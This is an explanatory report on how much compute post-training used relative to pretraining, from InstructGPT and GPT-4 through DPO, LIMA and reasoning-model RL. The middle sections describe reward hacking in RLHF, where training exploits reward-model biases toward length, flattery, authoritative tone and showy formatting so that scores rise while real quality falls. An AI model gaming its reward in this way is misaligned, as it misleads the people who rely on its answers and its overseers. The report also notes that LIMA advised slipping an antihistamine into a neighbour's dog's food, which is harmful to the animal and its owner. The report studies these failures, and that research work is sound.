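The GPT-4 system card shows that OpenAI used models as judges, but not how often. If a GPT-4 classifier reads a 1,000-token rubric along with a prompt and answer totaling 500 tokens, it uses 3,000N FLOP. RLHF on the same prompt and answer takes 9,000N FLOP, at 18N per token, so each rubric would add about a third to the compute, but only on the prompts where OpenAI used the classifiers.

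Producing comparisons with a model also takes little compute. If each pair in the invented-facts procedure needed twelve GPT-4 calls of a thousand tokens each, which is near the maximum for five repetitions, a million pairs would take about 0.03 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Models could therefore have removed the limit that human labour placed on feedback without using much compute, which would have made long RLHF runs easier to supply.

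The test doesn't rule out one percent, but it shows that OpenAI couldn't have reached that figure by repeating InstructGPT's post-training once on a bigger model.

### The case for a higher figure

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses a training time of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. Post-training with one percent of the pretraining compute would take about a day on the same chips, or two to three days if generation slowed RLHF as much as in the earlier GPU-hour example. OpenAI had time for many runs of that size in the seven months. If it had used a tenth of the chips for post-training throughout that period, post-training would have taken more than 20 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

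Most of that would have been development compute, though. The released model's final-run compute includes rounds that continued from the previous round's model, but not runs that OpenAI abandoned after the red-teamers found a problem. It's unclear from the system card which kind of retraining OpenAI did. Experiments can use more compute than final runs. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. That comparison includes pretraining, so it doesn't show that post-training had the larger overhead.

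A company-wide estimate also suggests a ratio above one percent. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis chart of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute, which shows 67 percent going to pretraining and 5 percent to post-training, including reinforcement learning, in the first quarter of 2024. By this estimate, post-training used about 7.5 percent as much compute as pretraining. But the estimate is for a period a year after GPT-4's release and covers everything the two companies were training, not one model's final runs, so each released model's own ratio could still have been near one percent. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so some of the 5 percent may have gone to them instead of RLHF.

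### The case for a lower figure

If the leak is right, OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on 43 times as many tokens as GPT-3. Post-training GPT-4 on as many tokens as InstructGPT would therefore have taken 0.04 percent of its pretraining compute. OpenAI would have needed about 24 times as many post-training tokens to reach one percent, and 43 times as many to match InstructGPT's 1.8 percent.

Human data grew quickly in this period, but perhaps not that quickly. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta had people compare about 1.4 million pairs of answers. That is roughly ten to twenty times as many answers as InstructGPT's labellers ranked. If OpenAI had expanded all of InstructGPT's post-training by the same factor for GPT-4, the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute would have been 0.4 to 0.9 percent. If the earlier reconstruction of InstructGPT's compute is right, more than four-fifths of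 that post-training compute would have gone on mixing in pretraining text. Without the text, the ratio would have been 0.15 percent or less.

OpenAI didn't disclose whether it still mixed pretraining text into RLHF. The unchanged exam scores are compatible with mixing, but a larger model may also have lost less ability in RLHF without it. Whether OpenAI mixed in pretraining text changes the estimate about as much as a sixfold increase in human data would.

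For GPT-4's final runs, a ratio of post-training to pretraining compute anywhere from a few hundredths of a percent to a few percent is compatible with what OpenAI disclosed. One percent is a reasonable guess, but it would mean that OpenAI increased its post-training compute about 37-fold within roughly a year of InstructGPT.

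## 2022 to 2023: why longer training against a reward model stopped paying

OpenAI could have used more compute for RLHF by training for longer. But a reward model only approximates human judgement, and it is reliable only for answers like those in the human comparisons it was trained on. As RLHF continues, the language model's answers gradually become less like those. Past some point, their scores keep rising while their quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

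In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against one reward model with varying intensity, and had human labellers compare the output with summaries by Reddit users. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse than the reward model predicted. In the most heavily trained models, a higher reward model score went with a lower human rating.

### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

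Finding where the decline begins requires a measure of how far training has moved a model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model π and the starting model π₀:

KL = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)],

where E is the average over prompts x and the answers y that the trained model writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the starting model answers a riddle with "a sponge" one time in ten, and the trained model gives that answer every time. The KL divergence on that riddle is log 10, or 2.3 nats. If training changed nothing, it is zero.

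A reward model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model generates n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 nats for the best of 10 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, because asking people to rate thousands of answers at every stage of training would take too long. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against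 each small reward model, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

One riddle from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter reward model scored highest was a sponge. Out of 100, it was a muddled description of a tornado. The small model scored the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, while the gold model scored them 0.48 and −0.34. Out of 30,000, the small model's highest-scoring answer was a pothole. The gold model scored it slightly above the sponge, a sign that the gold model was imperfect too.

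Single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting model's quality to zero, Gao and colleagues found that average gold scores fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast quality initially rises and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

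Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives a peak at

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with height βd*.

When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and therefore to the compute. The table shows an example with invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.25. Quality is in standard deviations of the gold score.

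| Length of run | d | KL (nats) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Standard | 4 | 16 | 1.01 |
| Double | 8 | 64 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 times | 10 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Triple | 12 | 144 | −0.25 |

Quality peaks at d = 4.06, almost exactly the length of the standard run. Half that run achieves 84 percent of the gain, and a run three times as long makes the model worse than it was before RLHF. Under the formula, quality returns to its starting level for any α and β when d reaches e times d*, or about 2.7 times the ideal amount of training. Longer pretraining causes no comparable loss of quality, at least while there is new text to train on.

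The gold model is the main weakness of this experiment. It belonged to the same family as the reward models it checked, so they may have shared errors that people would have caught. Its labels also contained no noise. However, Stiennon and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with human judges.

### Why quality falls

Random error alone would waste effort without making answers worse. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus independent noise of equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above average are then 1 point better in quality on average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still predicts a better answer.

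Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong in a consistent direction that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, even where people would find them tedious. Stiennon and colleagues had measured such a bias. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 63 percent.

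*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, an authoritative tone and showy formatting among the other traits that training can amplify in this way. It also describes related failures when the reward comes from another AI model or an automatic check.

### What would have made longer runs worthwhile

A larger reward model moves the peak to a larger d. In the reinforcement learning experiments, β fell steadily as the reward model grew, while α barely changed. In the example above, lowering β by a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.20, raises the peak from 1.01 to 1.48 and moves it from d = 4.06 to 7.39, so a run 1.8 times as long would be worthwhile.

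Replacing InstructGPT's small reward model with one as large as the policy would have raised RLHF compute only from roughly 10N to about 12N FLOP per token. Combined with a run 1.8 times as long, this would have slightly more than doubled InstructGPT's compute for learning from preferences, from at most 0.3 percent of pretraining compute to about 0.7 percent.

More preference data also helps, but only if it is new. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot. Developers therefore couldn't replace human labour by training a reward model for longer on the same comparisons.

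The return on human labour also diminishes. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by only about 1.1 percent, and doubling the model's size by about 1.8 percent. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what the data can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

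√min(log M, K).

Allowing more KL divergence than about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats to the useful KL divergence. Going from 30,000 comparisons, about the number of prompts for which InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers, to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by around a tenth.

In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root-of-a-logarithm curve explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so their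 KL budget in nats can't be converted into training steps.

Using a larger policy did not make longer training worthwhile either. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the larger policy improved less. GPT-4's larger size was therefore not by itself a reason to train it on more RLHF answers than InstructGPT.

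### Stopping in time

Developers limited over-optimisation mainly with a KL penalty, which deducts from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues argued that such a penalty keeps answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on and stops the model from giving the same answer every time.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like stopping the run early. Quality leveled off sooner with the penalty, but was no higher at any given KL divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a penalty so small in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they thought it might be unnecessary.

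The alternative is to save versions of the model during training and keep the best one. Choosing it properly requires people to rate each version, which is slow. Bai and colleagues used a quicker check. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored its answers with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger. The check can miss errors that both models share, so quality may have started to fall earlier.

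InstructGPT's RLHF run was about this long, at 256,000 answers. On the earlier estimates, one percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have been enough for 6 million to 150 million answers, or 40 to 1,000 times as many as in Anthropic's test. The point where longer training stops helping depends on the learning rate and the reward model, so 150,000 answers isn't a general limit. But OpenAI is unlikely to have used one percent on a single long run against one reward model of 2022 quality.

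### Fresh preferences in rounds

A developer can also repair the reward model and keep training. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week. They had crowdworkers compare answers from their best current model, added these comparisons to the older data, and trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The new comparisons covered the high-scoring answers on which the old reward model had been least reliable. Because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, they also showed people several versions of the model at once. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, though the researchers cautioned against reading much into this figure.

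Gao and colleagues worked out what rounds should achieve if α and β stayed the same each time. Covering a distance d in k equal rounds gives a quality of

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak then moves to k times its old distance and k times its old height. Gao and colleagues expected this formula to fail for large k, so it is too optimistic in implying that four rounds would justify four times the training and bring four times the gain.

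In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, heavy training pushed quality below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds quality stayed above that level. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant they tried.

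The most reliable variant pooled the preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from the instruction-tuned model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover. With restarts, the earlier policy runs count as development compute if only the last policy is released, so the final-run ratio stays low even after many rounds.

Each round also needs new feedback from people. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, considered fresh human feedback out of reach for most open-source groups. They replaced people with a preference model trained on public datasets, which brings back the problem of relying on a learned judge.

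### Ensembles and DPO

Several reward models together are harder to exploit than one, because an answer that takes advantage of one model's mistake may score poorly on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that ensembles helped. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found the same, but some failures survived because all the models in the ensemble made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared bias, which training then follows. Using five reward models the size of the policy instead of one would also raise the compute per RLHF token from 18N to 26N, without necessarily making a longer run worthwhile.

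Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, went the other way and removed the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the reward r minus a KL penalty with weight λ. The ideal policy for that goal is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/λ).

Turned around, this says that the reward of an answer equals λ log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Putting this into the reward model's loss makes the shared term cancel. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, what remains is

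−log σ(λ log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)) − λ log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x))).

The language model can minimise this loss directly on people's comparisons, as in ordinary supervised training, without generating new answers. Each token takes 6N FLOP for the update and 2N for the starting model's probabilities, or 8N in total, compared with 18N for PPO. The dataset also limits the number of tokens, unless developers go over it repeatedly. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion pretraining tokens, one pass over a million comparisons with 500 tokens per prompt and answer would take 0.13 percent of pretraining compute.

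DPO did not get rid of over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested seven penalty weights and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the KL divergence increased, quality rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted these results well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. Larger models over-optimised less, and one of the related methods, IPO, showed little or no decline at the largest size.

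### Larger reward models since 2024

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues later tested how much extra compute helped at larger scales. They trained more than 20 models on chat, mathematics and code, with policies and reward models of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Most of the gain came early in training. After that, more data raised the reward but barely improved performance. Sampling four answers per prompt instead of one helped, but going from eight to sixteen added little. In one comparison, PPO raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3. The researchers concluded that RLHF turned extra compute into performance less efficiently than pretraining did. Adding prompts could even make models worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts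 from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent lowered performance, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of good prompts.

Reward models themselves have benefited more from scale. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from a public question-and-answer site. The larger models' errors fell along a power law, as in pretraining, on more of the benchmarks than the smaller models' did. *RM-R1* (2025) trained reward models to reason before judging and found that larger ones gained more from this training, though some earlier families of ordinary reward models had not improved with size.

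More accurate judges don't always train better models, though. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, then used them to train story-writing models. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one improved the stories of a 4-billion-parameter writer about as much as doubling the writer's size. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on stories written by people, but they produced worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79 percent accuracy, trained a better writer than a later version with 82 percent.

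A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes rated the stories in these comparisons, and a small check with a different AI judge was inconclusive. In one of the settings where the simpler judge did better, 94 percent of the stories from the writer's best version opened with the same line, an obvious fault that the ratings did not reflect.

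## 2023: how far a small set of examples could go

Over-optimisation gave developers a reason to keep RLHF runs short. In 2023 many researchers also came to think long runs were unnecessary. If a base model already had the knowledge and skills of a good assistant, post-training only had to teach it the form of an assistant's answers, and a few examples might be enough.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, by which they meant instruction tuning and RLHF, only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" when interacting with people. A base model has been trained on forum arguments, recipes and exam answers and can continue any of them, so on this view post-training mainly gets it to write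 like a helpful expert.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit writing forum and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the same helpful tone. Training was ordinary instruction tuning, with no reward model or reinforcement learning.

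Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |

LIMA also tended to beat Alpaca 65B, which was trained from the same base model on 52,000 examples. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding just 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the proportion of excellent replies in longer chats from 45 to 76 percent.

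The table slightly overstates how close LIMA came to the best models because it counts ties in LIMA's favour. Crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4 outright 57 percent of the time. Most of the test prompts came from a second group of the paper's authors, who had been in contact with the group that wrote training examples.

LIMA's win over DaVinci003 is also weak evidence against RLHF, because OpenAI built DaVinci003 on a different base model. A cleaner test would have applied RLHF to LIMA itself. In the summarisation work of 2020, models trained with RLHF had beaten much larger ones trained only to imitate human summaries.

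Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product. LIMA responded unsafely to four of ten prompts with malicious intent. When a user proposed slipping something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, LIMA recommended an antihistamine.

### LIMA's post-training ratio

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, had pretrained the base model on about 1.4 trillion tokens. LIMA's examples came to about 750,000 tokens, and Zhou and colleagues went over them 15 times. Both stages take 6N FLOP per token, so the number of parameters cancels and the post-training ratio is

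(15 × 750,000) / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0008 percent.

The researchers kept a version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the examples, which had used 0.0003 to 0.0005 percent of pretraining compute. Even if every example had filled the model's 2,048-token window, all 15 passes would have used about 0.002 percent.

These figures are calculated from the published settings. LIMA's 15 passes over its training data took about 0.05 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 6,300 for pretraining. Pretraining used 2,048 chips for about three weeks. At the same speed, those chips would have finished all 15 passes in about 15 seconds.

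One percent of pretraining compute would have been enough for more than 1,200 such runs. If post-training could not have made a better assistant than LIMA from that base model, then InstructGPT's 1.8 percent was far more than necessary. But the calculation leaves out experiments and the work of choosing and writing the examples, which Zhou and colleagues described as hard to scale up.

### Prompting without training

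In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues got assistant behaviour without any post-training. Their method, URIAL, places short instructions and three example questions with answers before the user's question. Each example answer acknowledges the question, gives detailed points and closes with a summary and any safety warning. A base model continuing this text tends to answer the user's question in the same way.

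On 1,000 test instructions, URIAL matched or beat the post-trained versions of two strong base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. Its ratio of post-training to pretraining compute is zero. The extra prompt text takes compute to process when the model runs, but the text never changes, so a developer can process it once and store the result.

Lin and colleagues also examined what post-training changes, token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer questions, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. At each position they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's choice. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7 percent of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2 percent.

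Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The models mostly agreed on the tokens that carried facts. Two other pairs of base and post-trained models gave similar results. The differences shrank as an answer went on.

This comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is, because at every position it continues an answer that the chat model has written up to that point. On its own, the base model might never have begun such an answer. Eight percent of a 250-token answer is 20 tokens, and any of them can change the rest of the answer.

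URIAL also relied on earlier post-training. Lin and colleagues modelled their example answers on the structured, polite style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Copying that style took far less compute than finding a style that people like would have taken.

### What comparisons of chat answers missed

LIMA and URIAL do not show that post-training needs little compute, because a good chat answer is not a reliable sign of ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained base models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of their best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

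The picture changed when they tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before training | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training the models to imitate ChatGPT broadly made them sound like it but also made them less accurate. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors.

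This weakens the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis more than it weakens the hypothesis itself. Gudibande and colleagues agreed that models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA version got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, using the same judging prompt as Zhou and colleagues, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version 0.24 percent of the time.

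They also tested whether more data would help. Formatting errors largely disappeared after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. For mathematics, coding and questions that require several steps, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b depends on the model and task. If b were 5, doubling the accuracy would take 32 times as many examples. The curve can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100 percent, but it contradicts the idea that a small dataset exhausts what instruction tuning can do.

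This doesn't mean that post-training needed much more compute. The largest dataset in these experiments had 15,000 examples, and training made three passes over it. If each example had 500 tokens, this training would take about 0.002 percent of the compute needed to pretrain the same model on a trillion tokens. A developer could use a dataset of this size for each of hundreds of skills and stay below one percent.

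### Style as part of the value

Lambert objects to the word "superficial". He argues that style is part of what makes information useful, and that people pay for it elsewhere, such as when a retelling of familiar material becomes a bestseller. He attributes the very high scores of Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, to their succinct and clever personality. Because Arena measures users' preferences, those scores are better evidence for the value of style than for any claim about harder skills.

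Lambert also argues that RLHF done well raises benchmark scores. The small gain that Hou and colleagues got from PPO gives this some support. OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, improved more: its average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated its post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. Because they updated the whole post-training recipe, it is unclear how much of the gain came from preference training.

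Lambert cites an early note from Alibaba's Qwen team, which found that preference training with DPO improved people's ratings of its models but lowered benchmark scores.

Lambert's alternative is an "elicitation theory", in which post-training draws out abilities the base model already has but cannot reliably use. He compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, from which a good team gets more speed over a season. He accepts LIMA's premise that pretraining supplies most of the potential, but not its conclusion that a small set of examples is enough to bring it out. Lambert thinks the theory probably holds only for lighter post-training, not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind recent frontier models.

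### Eliciting or teaching

Reasoning models were a harder test of the hypothesis, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had greatly improved their mathematics and coding. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the base models could already solve the same problems given enough attempts. They used pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt usually fails on the first, but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128.

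The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses didn't explain this, because of 25 very hard GSM8K problems that a base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add them.

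*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

But pass@k can hide new abilities. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so the model can become unable to solve some problems while learning to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains of up to 42 percent in pass@128, but only on problems slightly harder than those covered in pretraining.

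Even so, 256 failures show only that a solution was rare, and a rare solution is hard to distinguish from a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains why. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It gets all 50 right about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98 percent, the model succeeds 36 percent of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now regularly solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

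Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. If the model already produces complete solutions sometimes, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could perform every component reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills was enough to get learning started.

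A pattern similar to Lin and colleagues' token-level finding appears in reasoning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4 percent of the time. This raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" was enough to achieve about a third of the gain. The small number of changed tokens in Lin and colleagues' study therefore didn't show that the changes were unimportant.

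A narrower version of the superficial alignment hypothesis has survived. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ },

the length of the shortest program P that reaches that performance using the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of new weights. The hypothesis then says that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. For some tasks, the researchers reached strong performance with 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file.

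However, getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. By this measure, post-training makes abilities much easier to reach, even if pretraining supplied them.

Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program, so having little to teach a model doesn't mean that teaching it takes little compute. Qu counts both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 as amplification of an ability the model already has. But if the attempts are equally long, generating one success takes 20,000 times as much compute in the second case.

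The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggest that reinforcement learning can be worth the compute it uses. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened moves that were already likely, while on hard ones it also made correct moves more likely when they had been nearly absent. As the total compute budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent, judged by success on the first attempt. For larger models, more reinforcement learning barely improved success within 16 attempts, and extra pretraining was often a better use of the compute.

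## 2023 to 2024: more money for people and data, little more training compute

While some researchers were testing how much post-training could achieve with a thousand examples, large companies were spending far more on it than before. In *The state of post-training in 2025*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimated the full cost of post-training for three generations of Meta's models.

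| Model | Lambert's estimate | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (early 2023) | Far below $1 million | Instruction tuning only |
| Llama 2 (mid-2023) | $10–20 million | 1.4 million human comparisons, RLHF, safety work |
| Llama 3.1 (mid-2024) | Over $50 million | A similar amount of preference data, a team of about 200, larger models |

These are an outsider's guesses, and Lambert thought the true figure for Llama 3.1 could be much higher. He based them mainly on staff numbers and data costs, and compute raised the totals further. Staff alone could account for the last figure, since 200 people at $250,000 each cost $50 million.

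Renting the chips for pretraining would have cost about as much. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on those models, gives 3.3 million A100 GPU-hours for pretraining all four sizes, or about $13 million at the earlier price of $4 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, or about $62 million at $2 an hour. These estimates leave out the staff and data that pretraining also needs, and Lambert still considered post-training far cheaper overall. But on these estimates, post-training cost most of what the pretraining chips did, while its training compute stayed close to or below one percent of pretraining's.

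### The price of a comparison

The price of human judgement was a third reason to keep post-training short, after over-optimisation and the success of small datasets. Lambert puts each human comparison at $5 to $20. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats an estimate from Interconnects that Meta spent around $8 million on Llama 2's preference data, which works out at $5.64 per comparison. Both figures come from Interconnects, so they aren't independent.

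For each comparison, Meta's labellers wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and recorded how much better it was. Many comparisons came partway through a conversation. The conversation and one answer together averaged about 800 tokens, including 234 for the answer.

The compute for the same comparison costs very little. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates both answers, and a reward model of the same size then trains on them once. The total is about 1,600 tokens, counting the conversation separately for each answer. Each token takes the usual 2N FLOP for generation and 6N for training, where N is the number of parameters. The example also assumes A100 chips at $4 an hour, with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, running at 5 percent of that speed for generation and 40 percent for training.

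| Item | FLOP | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating both answers | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 14 seconds | 1.6 cents |
| Training the reward model on them | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5 seconds | 0.6 cents |
| Human judgement | None | None | $5–20 |

On these assumptions, the compute for all 1.4 million comparisons would cost about $31,000, and the human labels would cost $7 million to $28 million, or 230 to 900 times as much.

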